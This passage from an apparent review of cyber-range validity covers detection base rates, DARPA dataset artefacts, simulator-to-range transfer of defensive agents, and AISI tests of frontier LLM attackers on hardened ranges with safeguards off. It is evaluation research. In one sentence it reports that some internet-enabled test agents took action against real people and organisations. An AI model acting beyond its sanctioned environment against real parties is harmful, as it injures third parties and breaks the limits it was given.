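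An agent built on a large language model can read raw logs and type its own commands, so its modelling gap is probably smaller in those respects, but the problems with time and scoring remain. Hicks and colleagues rely mostly on expert judgement and don't estimate how much each part of the gap contributes. Developers can therefore use their framework to find likely weaknesses, but not to calculate how many points to subtract from a range score.

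Ranges do fairly well on the technical part of the virtualisation gap and much worse on the rest:

| Feature | On a typical range | Likely effect on a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Software and protocols | Mostly the real ones | Fairly trustworthy, except where timing is important |
| Topology | Similar layout of machines and firewalls | Trustworthy for networks with that layout |
| Attack steps | Real tools and techniques, in a planned order | Trustworthy for the attacks included |
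| Scale | Far fewer machines and events | Slow or overloaded systems may go unnoticed |
| Clutter | Few forgotten machines, odd devices or harmless faults | Too few false alarms |
| User habits | Scripts that repeat themselves | A tool may learn to recognise the scripts |
| Organisational delay | Nobody waits for permission to disconnect a server | Response looks too fast |
| Stakes | Mistakes cost points | People may act more boldly than they would at work |
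| Attackers who adapt | Often a fixed attack profile, unless a human red team takes part | Defence looks too strong |

Hicks and colleagues do not discuss organisational delay or stakes, which become important once people have to approve what a system does. Even the technical rows need some caution. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019), in *Virtually the Same*, noted that little research had examined how well virtual testbeds match physical ones. In *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, the same team notes that virtualisation adds delays and reduces how much data a network can carry. Swiler, in *White paper on Verification and Validation for Cyber Emulation Models*, argues that anyone who uses a model to predict a real system needs to determine how accurate the model is. For ranges, that takes direct comparisons, including trials that move an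 agent from a simulator to a range.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Attacks make up a much larger share of events on a range than on a live network, because nobody wants to pay for an exercise in which almost nothing happens. This share is called the base rate, and it has an enormous effect on how many alarms are true. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, both on the range and in operation:

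| | Range | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Attacks among them | 100 (1 in 10) | 100 (1 in 100,000) |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9 | about 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 91% | about 0.1% |

The detector is exactly as good in both columns. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of true alarms = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

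Here b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events it flags. When b is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless f is tiny too.

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that had a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belonged to an attack. If a detector caught every attack and flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Catching fewer attacks made much less difference. With the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be true if the detector caught only 70% of attacks.

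Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, and real networks vary. But he expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more log data and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly. He also thought that analysts who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

Barbieri and colleagues produced a small version of the same effect. They kept the agent and the attack's five malicious events unchanged and added copies of three harmless events that look suspicious. The share of flagged events that were malicious fell from 100% with no copies to 62% with one copy of each and 29% with four.

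The hospitals' tool has an easier task than Axelsson's detector because it only receives events that other software has already flagged. If one in 1,000 of those alarms is a real attack, and the tool has the same 95% and 1% rates, about 9% of the alarms it moves to the top will be real attacks. Analysts could perhaps accept that, but the range results would have led them to expect a much higher share. The developers should also be wary of praise for how often the tool is right to close an alarm, because a tool that closed every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

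### What a perfect score in 12 runs is worth

Range tests of AI agents can be slow and expensive, so a high score may come from only a few runs. Suppose a system succeeds in all 12 of its runs. A system with a true success rate of 78% would do this about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so testers can put a 95% one-sided lower bound of only about 78% on the success rate. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 runs without a failure, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

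*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts this sort of question in a separate category, statistical conclusion validity. For new claims about cause and effect, it sets a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. At that threshold, 12 successes in 12 runs would support a lower bound of only 64% on the success rate.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but on a range they may not be. The agents tested on Crate always took the same action when given the same input, so any variation between runs had to come from the network, the users or the attacker. If those hardly vary, the twelfth run from the same snapshot adds very little information to the first.

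The bound also applies only to networks like the one tested. Twelve runs on one network may show how reliably a system defends that network, but they are a sample of one for hospital networks in general. To apply the 78% to all hospitals, the testers would need 12 successes on 12 networks picked at random from all hospitals.

Measuring false alarm rates takes far bigger samples. To show with the same confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless events, testers would have to run about 300,000 such events without a false alarm. User emulation can generate that many fairly easily, but if ten scripts produce them all, the effective sample size is closer to ten.

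### When the mix of situations changes

The overall score on a range depends on how often each kind of situation comes up there, and the mix in operation will be different. If testers have a separate score for each kind, they can adjust for this with a weighted average:

expected live score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the system's score in one kind of situation on the range, and each w is that situation's share of the total on the live network. The shares add up to 1. Suppose the hospitals divide attacks into two kinds:

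| Kind of attack | Share on the range | Share on the live network | Caught on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, such as ransomware that scans every machine | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Quiet, such as an intruder with a stolen password | 20% | 70% | 40% |

On the range, the tool catches 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% of attacks. With the live network's mix of attacks, it should catch 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%.

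The adjusted figure is better but less certain. If the range test had 100 attacks, only 20 were quiet, and the tool caught 8 of those. Its true catch rate for quiet attacks could be from about 19% to 64%, so the live figure could be from about 42% to 73%. The adjustment also assumes that quiet attacks are as hard to catch on the range as at the hospital, which depends on the range's fidelity.

The weights are also difficult to get right. Brunswik criticised psychologists for sampling people to represent a population but not sampling the situations they put them in. *Keep it real* explains that he wanted them to sample situations just as carefully. The hospitals could follow his advice by drawing their range scenarios at random from records of past incidents, but those records would contain too few quiet attacks, which more often go unnoticed.

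Reweighting can't account for situations the range never contained. Suppose 20% of attacks on the live network arrive through a supplier's software update, and the range had none of these. The other 80% contribute 0.8 × 56.5, or about 45 percentage points. The supplier attacks could add 0 to 20 more, so the expected score lies somewhere between 45% and 65% even if every other number is exact. Choosing different weights can't narrow this range, because nobody has measured the tool's score on supplier attacks. The developers would have to add such attacks to the cyber range or find out how the tool handles them on the live network.

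## Controlled comparisons between one test environment and the next

Researchers can measure part of a validity gap directly by running the same detector or agent in two environments and changing as little else as possible. Most such comparisons involve no human participants, so they are easier to repeat than exercises, and the cause of a difference is clearer. The earliest comparisons tested intrusion detectors, which read network traffic or logs and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack.

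### The DARPA evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA in 1998 and again in 1999. Recordings of a real network would have exposed private data and details of actual intrusions, so the laboratory built a testbed and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a testbed that imitated a small government site. The laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against it.

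Eight organisations entered 18 detection systems in the 1999 DARPA evaluation. They first received three weeks of recorded traffic. Two of those weeks contained no attacks, so developers could train their detectors on normal traffic, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. Three months later the organisations received two more weeks of traffic and had to report the attacks in it. According to Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, the top four systems found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, at a setting that allowed no more than ten false alarms a day.

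In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh called Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation of intrusion detectors the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation he knew of, but argued that nobody had shown its data to be suitable for testing detectors. The laboratory said its background traffic resembled months of traffic from Air Force bases, but it specified a match only in the wording of emails. Because false alarms come from harmless traffic, the false-alarm figures had little support. McHugh also expected the data to have a lasting influence on how researchers built detectors.

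He passed on a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in software that picks out words in recorded speech. Moshier had used a standard set of recordings mainly to compare techniques, and even those comparisons came out differently when he switched to another set. They became stable only with a much larger database.

### How the testbed gave attacks away

Mahoney and Chan, at the Florida Institute of Technology, confirmed McHugh's suspicion with a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte from the first packet of each incoming connection, stores every value that appeared in the attack-free training data, and raises an alarm at any new value. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as good as the top systems in the original evaluation.

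It succeeded because of artefacts, accidental features of the testbed that distinguished attacks from everything else. One of them involved a number called time to live (TTL):

1. Every internet packet carries a TTL, and each router on the way subtracts one. A packet caught in a loop therefore expires eventually. The sender's computer picks the starting value, for instance 128.
2. On the testbed, different physical machines generated the background traffic and the attacks, even when both used the same internet address.
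3. Attack packets arrived with a TTL one lower than background packets, for example 126 instead of 127. Mahoney and Chan believed that the separate machines caused this.
4. The attack-free traffic contained only 9 of the 256 possible values, so a detector could quickly learn them all.
5. An attack packet then arrived with a value the detector had never seen, and the detector raised an alarm. It had identified the machine that sent the packet and knew nothing about what the packet did.

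A real attacker could be any number of routers away, so this clue would be useless outside the testbed. To check, Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of traffic from a university department's server and ran the detector again:

| Byte the detector read | Artificial traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Third byte of sender's address | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
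| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| High byte of the TCP window size | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The real traffic was much more varied. It contained 177 TTL values and connections opened by 24,924 different computers, compared with 29 computers in the artificial traffic. Browsers and other web clients sent 807 different identification strings instead of 5. After training on such traffic, the detector encountered few new values, and most of those were harmless.

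The exact numbers depend on that one server, and the mixture made only the background traffic more realistic, because the attacks were still Lincoln Laboratory's. Mahoney and Chan also ran five more sophisticated detectors, which found fewer attacks in the mixed traffic but detected them for more plausible reasons.

### Whether later datasets fixed the problem

Lincoln Laboratory later built a more adaptable testbed called LARIAT. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann's *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* presents it as a way to simplify developing and testing detectors. Other researchers kept using the old recordings and simplified versions of them. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) have largely replaced them in recent research.

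The replacements have newer attacks, but detectors trained on them still do badly elsewhere. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used two CIC datasets, from 2017 and 2018, which share attack types and measurements but come from differently arranged networks. The researchers trained three standard methods on one dataset and tested them on the other:

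| Method | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018: attacks caught / alarms that were true | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017: attacks caught / alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 68% / 90% | 40% / 54% |
| AdaBoost | 37% / 88% | 63% / 33% |
| XGBoost | 24% / almost 100% | 30% / 26% |

Random forest caught the most attacks in one direction and AdaBoost in the other. A developer who used only one of these datasets could therefore have chosen the wrong method, as Moshier's experience suggests.

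Shortcuts similar to the TTL artefact probably explain some of the loss. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) reports that a detector called LUCID had an F1 score of 94.89%, which fell below 50% when the features it was using as shortcuts were altered or removed. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are true.) The paper also reports that another model needed only 1% of a CIC dataset to reach an F1 score of about 93%, a sign that the data were very repetitive.

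Researchers have started to look for such flaws before they use a dataset. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero and colleagues, 2019) describes software that runs statistical tests for suspicious regularities, which should catch a problem like the TTL artefact. A recent dataset for connected devices leaves out internet addresses and port numbers, so that detectors have to learn from behaviour. These repairs are sensible, but they deal with known clues. Only a test on traffic from another network can show whether a detector depends on a clue that nobody has noticed.

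### Water plants and other industrial testbeds

Industrial testbeds avoid some of this artificiality because they contain real machinery. The best known is probably Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) in Singapore, a small working plant that takes water through six stages, from raw storage through filtration to distribution. *ShaTS* (2025) reports that SWaT records data from its sensors and equipment every second and that the standard dataset covers 11 days, seven of normal operation and four during which researchers attacked the plant.

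A detector for such a plant usually learns how the sensors behave together on normal days and flags departures from that pattern. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) follows this procedure on SWaT and then separately on WADI, a testbed that distributes water in three stages. Good scores on both would show that developers can train the same kind of detector for two plants, but not that a detector trained on one plant works at the other. The detector usually couldn't read the other plant's data without changes, because the sensors are different.

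Changes over time can make a detector less accurate even within the same plant. *CANDI* (2026) shows examples of test data shifting away from the training data in SWaT and other standard benchmarks, and proposes adapting detectors while they run. A worn pump or a change in water demand could cause such a shift without any attack. At one reading per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings will do so about 860 times a day. Detectors also look better on SWaT than they would at a working plant because attacks make up about 12% of the test readings, according to *SRLR* (2025).

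Tests across industrial networks have given poor results too. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) found that small detectors for connected industrial devices failed when the network changed. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 99.79% accurate on TON IoT, which comes from a testbed of connected devices, and 95.08% on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset. Its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. An extra percentage point of accuracy within one dataset is therefore of very little use to a plant operator.

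### What a simulator score is made of

An agent takes actions that change what happens next, whereas a detector only labels its input. Developers train agents mostly in simulators because an attack episode takes milliseconds in a simulator but minutes on emulated machines, according to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025).

Researchers should know what a simulator score measures before they test whether it carries over to a range. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined the simulator behind CAGE Challenge 4, a contest that has become a standard test for teams of defending agents. If an agent gives an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator ignores the order without reporting an error. If the order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point.

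KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two main published defenders, check whether they are busy before they act. When Rice and colleagues turned this check off in H-MARL, its score fell by 146 points per episode, more than its normal loss of about 131 points. The actions carried out on the simulated network were identical, so the defence was as good as before. Chance also affects the scores. The audit found that two runs of the same defender could differ by up to 14.9 points, whereas less than 5 points separated first and second place in the contest.

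Changing the attacker had a much larger effect. Rice and colleagues made the attacker move faster towards full control of a machine and concentrate on doing damage, but did not change the actions available to it. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. H-MARL still lost less, so the original test ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated how much each would lose.

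A smaller change broke the Cardiff agent, a defender from the earlier CAGE Challenge 2. That simulator has a fast attacker and a slower, wandering one, and the agent has a separate strategy for each. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a minor, realistic change to the simulation made the agent use its strategy for the fast attacker against the slow one. In the worst case its score was 1,982% lower, so its losses were about 21 times as large.

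### Defenders moved from a simulator to a range

The developers of CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE contests, also tested agents on emulated machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that agents trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the emulated machines. Other researchers can't readily repeat that test because, according to *NASimEmu* (2023), CybORG's developers never published the emulator and later stopped work on it.

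NASimEmu offered a simulator and an emulator that could run the same agent. CyGIL, described in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), instead generates its simulator automatically from recordings of the emulated network, so an agent practises with the same actions it will use later. If the recordings leave out something important, the developers collect more and rebuild the simulator. In the paper's example, the agent found the best course of action after one such round. However, the simulator can only reproduce what happened during the recordings.

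*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports a larger test of simulator-trained defenders. The researchers trained two agents in the MAL Simulator, which represents an attack as a graph of steps, where completing one step makes others possible. Training took two million simulated decisions and varied the attacker, its starting point and the network layout. The agents then defended a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate without further training. At Crate's pace of one decision every 30 seconds, two million decisions would have taken almost two years on a single copy of the network.

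A translation layer connected the agents to the machines. In the simulator, an agent learns directly which attack steps have occurred. On Crate, it must rely on Wazuh, a monitoring program that raises alerts when log entries match its rules. The researchers ran the automated attacker and the simulated users for a week and assigned the resulting alerts by hand to 11 attack steps. Software then checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and entered the matching steps in a database, which the agent read. The layer also translated the agent's actions into changes on the network. If the agent marked a machine as "not present", the software shut it down, and if it marked a connection as "restricted", the software added a firewall rule that cut the machine off from other parts of the network.

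The researchers designed this mapping to miss few attacks, which meant accepting more false alerts. Without an attacker, it falsely reported each attack step in 1.7% of the 30-second intervals. With simulated users, the rate was 3.3%, or about eight false reports of each step in a two-hour episode. One agent had trained on perfect observations and the other with errors added at a rate of 1%.

The study does not set simulator scores beside the range scores, so the clearest comparison is between episodes on Crate with and without simulated users. Costs combine the damage from the attack with the loss of machines the defender shut down or isolated. These are the average costs against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server:

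| Defender | Cost without users | Cost with users |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that reacts to every observed attack step | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on perfect observations | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with 1% errors | 3,214 | 5,812 |

Simulated users roughly doubled the cost of every active defence. For the agent trained with errors, damage from the attack hardly changed, but the cost of its own actions rose from 1,541 to 4,157 because it kept responding to harmless activity. Training with errors was still an easy and effective improvement, even though the simulator's error rate was lower than Crate's false-alert rate.

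Doing nothing had the lowest cost here, partly because this attacker ignored most of the network and shutting machines down had a high cost. Against an attacker that explored more widely, with users present, the agent trained with errors had an average cost of 8,597, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. The other two active defences still had higher costs than doing nothing.

Some of the losses had mundane causes. The monitoring software was missing from the machine where the attacker started, so the agents could never expel the attacker, although they could in the simulator. One kind of attack step never registered. Commands sometimes failed because a queue was full, but the agent's database recorded them as successful. In the terms of Hicks and colleagues, the failed commands are part of the virtualisation gap, and the missing attack step is part of the modelling gap.

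The researchers fixed other mistakes before the final tests. Their original command for isolating a machine also stopped it from sending alerts, so the agent could not see what happened there. The simulated users could turn machines back on after the agent had shut them down. For several rounds the attacker malfunctioned, and the researchers thought the agents were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that they ran the attacker unopposed at the start of each day, a check that any range could copy with little effort.

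### Attackers moved between simulators

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tried to move attacking agents between simulators without retraining them. They trained an agent in CyberWheel, a simulator with fairly simple observations, and used a translation layer to connect it to a new simulator. The layer is based on the kill chain, the usual sequence of stages in an attack, from finding machines to stealing data. It rewrites the new simulator's observations as a list of machines and the stage each has reached. The agent chooses which machine to attack next, and the layer turns that choice into an action the new simulator accepts.

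The numbers in that list can still follow different patterns in different simulators. The researchers therefore added an alignment step, a small neural network trained to make observations from two simulators hard to tell apart. They tested the agent in NetSecGame, a simulator that resembles CyberWheel fairly closely, where an agent acting at random won 0.2% of the time:

| Set-up | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
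|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation layer | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation layer and alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Saika and colleagues stress that alignment reduced the gap between the two simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points. But the gap shrank because the agent became much worse in CyberWheel, and it did not improve in NetSecGame. Someone who wanted to use the agent in NetSecGame would have no reason to prefer the version with the smaller gap.

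Alignment helped much more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. With the translation layer alone, the agent did almost nothing and lost every time, because the same entry in its observations now meant something different. With alignment, it won all 20 attempts, but they were all on one chain-shaped network. They support a lower bound of only 86% on the success rate there, by the same calculation as for 12 successes in 12 runs.

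Saika and colleagues also worked with emulated machines, but they don't report how often transferred agents succeed in attacking them. Instead, they compared the mix of actions chosen by transferred agents with that of an agent run on the emulator, using a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical. Transferred agents scored 0.085 and 0.087, and the original CyberWheel agent scored 0.111. An agent can choose a suitable mix of actions and still fail to break in, for instance if its attack is meant for a different version of the software. They list such version mismatches among the obstacles on emulated machines, along with delayed feedback and services that behave inconsistently. They leave the full emulation test for later work.

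### The same attack in different logs

Translation can cause losses even when the simulator stays the same. In ARENA, Barbieri and colleagues changed only the log format, and in the third format their simpler rule-based agent could not trace every malicious event. They did not train an agent in one environment and move it to another.

The third format contained all the evidence the agent needed but spread the 11 events over 16 rows, more than the agent's reading allowance. Barbieri and colleagues varied the allowance between 8 and 16 rows without changing what the rule-based agents could trace, so the loss occurred because these agents couldn't connect related rows. Claude Opus 4.8 also exceeded its allowance in the third format, but a single run isn't enough to establish whether that was why it did so badly there.

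The same method could work in the earlier hospital example. If the hospitals use different monitoring products, the developers could replay one recorded attack in each product's log format before the supervised trial. This would take little time and require no live attacks.

### Training on the range itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the move from simulator to range by training their defender, FOE-Dreamer, directly on emulated machines. Their network has eight machines with real software and simulated users. The defender makes a decision every five seconds, and an episode lasts about eight minutes. Three days of training on one copy of the network therefore allows only about 500 episodes, so the defender also learns a model of how the network behaves and practises on episodes that the model generates. After three days, its losses were about half those of two standard methods with the same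 computing resources.

This removes one source of error, but the defender may still learn the peculiarities of the range. The defender faced only two scripted attackers, one that retreats at the first sign of a decoy and one that continues if the target looks valuable. Du and Kiekintveld explain that their network has no real users or attackers, but they call it "operational", so a hurried reader could easily mistake the result for one from a live network.

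None of these agent studies includes a live network. Rice and colleagues know of no defensive agent in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Any estimate of how well such an agent would perform in production is therefore inferred from its performance on a range. The drop in performance from simulator to range is a poor guide to live performance, because both lack real users and attackers.

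### A comparison that reaches real computers

Malware detection is one area where researchers have measured the last step, from test environment to live use. Developers usually train a behavioural detector on programs run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what each program does, but the detector then has to judge programs running on people's own computers. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods on about a million recordings of programs on real Windows machines, obtained from an anti-malware company.

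With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the methods caught about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings and about 17% in recordings from real computers. Kaya and colleagues traced much of the difference to two causes:

- **Harder cases.** Simpler checks, such as lists of known malware, normally run first, so a behavioural detector sees only the programs these can't classify. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test for this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%.
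- **Different behaviour.** Related malware does nearly the same thing every time in a sandbox but varies on real computers. Some malware also recognises a sandbox and stops early, which teaches the detector that very short recordings are malicious. That clue is absent on real computers.

Every malicious program in the real-world data had already got past the company's other defences, so the 17% is not the detection rate of a whole anti-malware product. Cyber ranges also differ from malware sandboxes, so the 78-point drop can't simply be subtracted from a range score. But both causes of the drop could easily affect the hospitals' tool, which would receive only the alarms that other software could not resolve and would have learned from scripted attacks.

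Training on recordings from real computers raised the detection rate to about 49%, and further improvements to the method raised it to 52%. Even then, the detectors recovered less than half of what they had lost.

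## What AI attackers achieve on ranges, and what those ranges leave out

Testers can connect an attacker built on a large language model to a range without first putting it through weeks of trial and error in a simulator. They give it hacking tools and a goal, then let it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget. AISI has done this with successive models on harder and harder networks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models on cyber ranges because its narrower tests cover one skill at a time, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Models were also getting better at the narrow tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before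 April 2025.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in. The benchmark *AgentCyberRange* does include breaking in, but only through web applications.

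Each model in the table had ten attempts at The Last Ones. The Claude models had a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. A second range, Cooling Tower, is built around operational technology.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
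| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an early gentic.news report on AISI's findings gives 2 of 10, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers a later AISI announcement, gives 3 of 10. A difference of one run hardly matters with samples this small. The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the earlier one, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

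AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. These averages make the progress look steadier than it was. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.6.

When a model stalls partway through a range, it's hard to know why. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stalled model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. The steps also come in sequence, so a model that can't do step 12 never gets to try step 20, even if it could have done it.

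Cooling Tower had the same problem, but worse. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment, so, as AISI said, its failure was not evidence that it would be bad at attacking a power station. Someone who read only the score might have concluded that industrial systems were safe from it.

Whether an AI attacker fails also depends on its token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI later found that raising token limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the field appears to advance. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a determined criminal could easily afford a larger one.

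### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and use a way into a network where nobody has deliberately left one.

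*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, keeps a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and runs software that detects attacks on individual machines. Each model started with a machine that could reach the network, but without an account on the company's Windows systems. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

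AISI tested two versions of OpenAI's Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

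A larger token budget doesn't explain the improvement since the spring. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than Mythos Preview was allowed on The Last Ones, a far easier network. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, run experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%. The test conditions also favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with those models. The detection software worked automatically, but there was no human or AI security team to respond to what it found.

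A misconfigured router in the network also let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over machines at the network's edge. The success rates therefore come from an easier test than the one AISI had designed. Real companies make this kind of mistake too, though, and it got into the finished network even though experts had reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that models can compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody planned. The router error doesn't undermine that conclusion, since nobody planned the error either, but it does mean the result can't show that the models would succeed every time against a well-run company. The NCSC still responded the same day, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and warning that AI progress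 changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### What the ranges lack, and which way that pushes the result

AISI is open about the differences between its ranges and real networks. It says that the lack of defenders and defensive tools made the older ranges easier targets. It doesn't give a direction for every other difference, so several of the entries below are judgements:

| Condition on the range | Likely effect on the models' success rate |
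|---|---|
| No security team responding | Too high |
| No penalty for setting off alarms, and few defensive tools (older ranges) | Too high |
| Some Windows protections off, and no security updates from September 2026 or later (Zero Energy) | Too high for a well-maintained network |
| Unintended route to internal systems (Zero Energy) | Too high |
| Narrow goal (Zero Energy) | Too high if the attacker's real aim takes further steps |
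| Safeguards off | Too high for ordinary users, about right for anyone who can get round the safeguards |
| No forgotten machines or outdated software (Zero Energy) | Too low, because these are often easy ways in |
| Limited budget, basic software around the model, no human guidance | Too low |
| No real users (Zero Energy) | Unclear, because there is nobody to deceive but also nobody to notice anything odd |
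| Small network with no cloud services (Zero Energy) | Unclear, because there is less to search but also less to attack |

AISI turned off the Windows protections because they did not work well on virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. Turning them off made the attack easier. A real office computer would not have that problem, and this difference is part of the virtualisation gap that Hicks and colleagues describe.

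Builders also have to decide whether to give agents internet access. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent without the internet is at a disadvantage. For that reason, AISI enabled access in July 2026, when it compared an old range with a new one in 122 runs. Some agents then took action against real people and organisations.

The most important omission is probably the security team. On a range where alarms have no consequences, a model can try one approach after another without having to avoid detection. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, has a separate set of short tasks on evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on those tasks of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same suite, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models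 were furthest apart on Zero Energy but almost level on evasion, the skill that a watchful security team would test most.

Irregular's evasion tasks are short and may not resemble hiding in a company network for days. But the results suggest that the gap between the two models on Zero Energy would have been smaller if somebody had been watching. AISI could test this by adding responders and repeating the runs.

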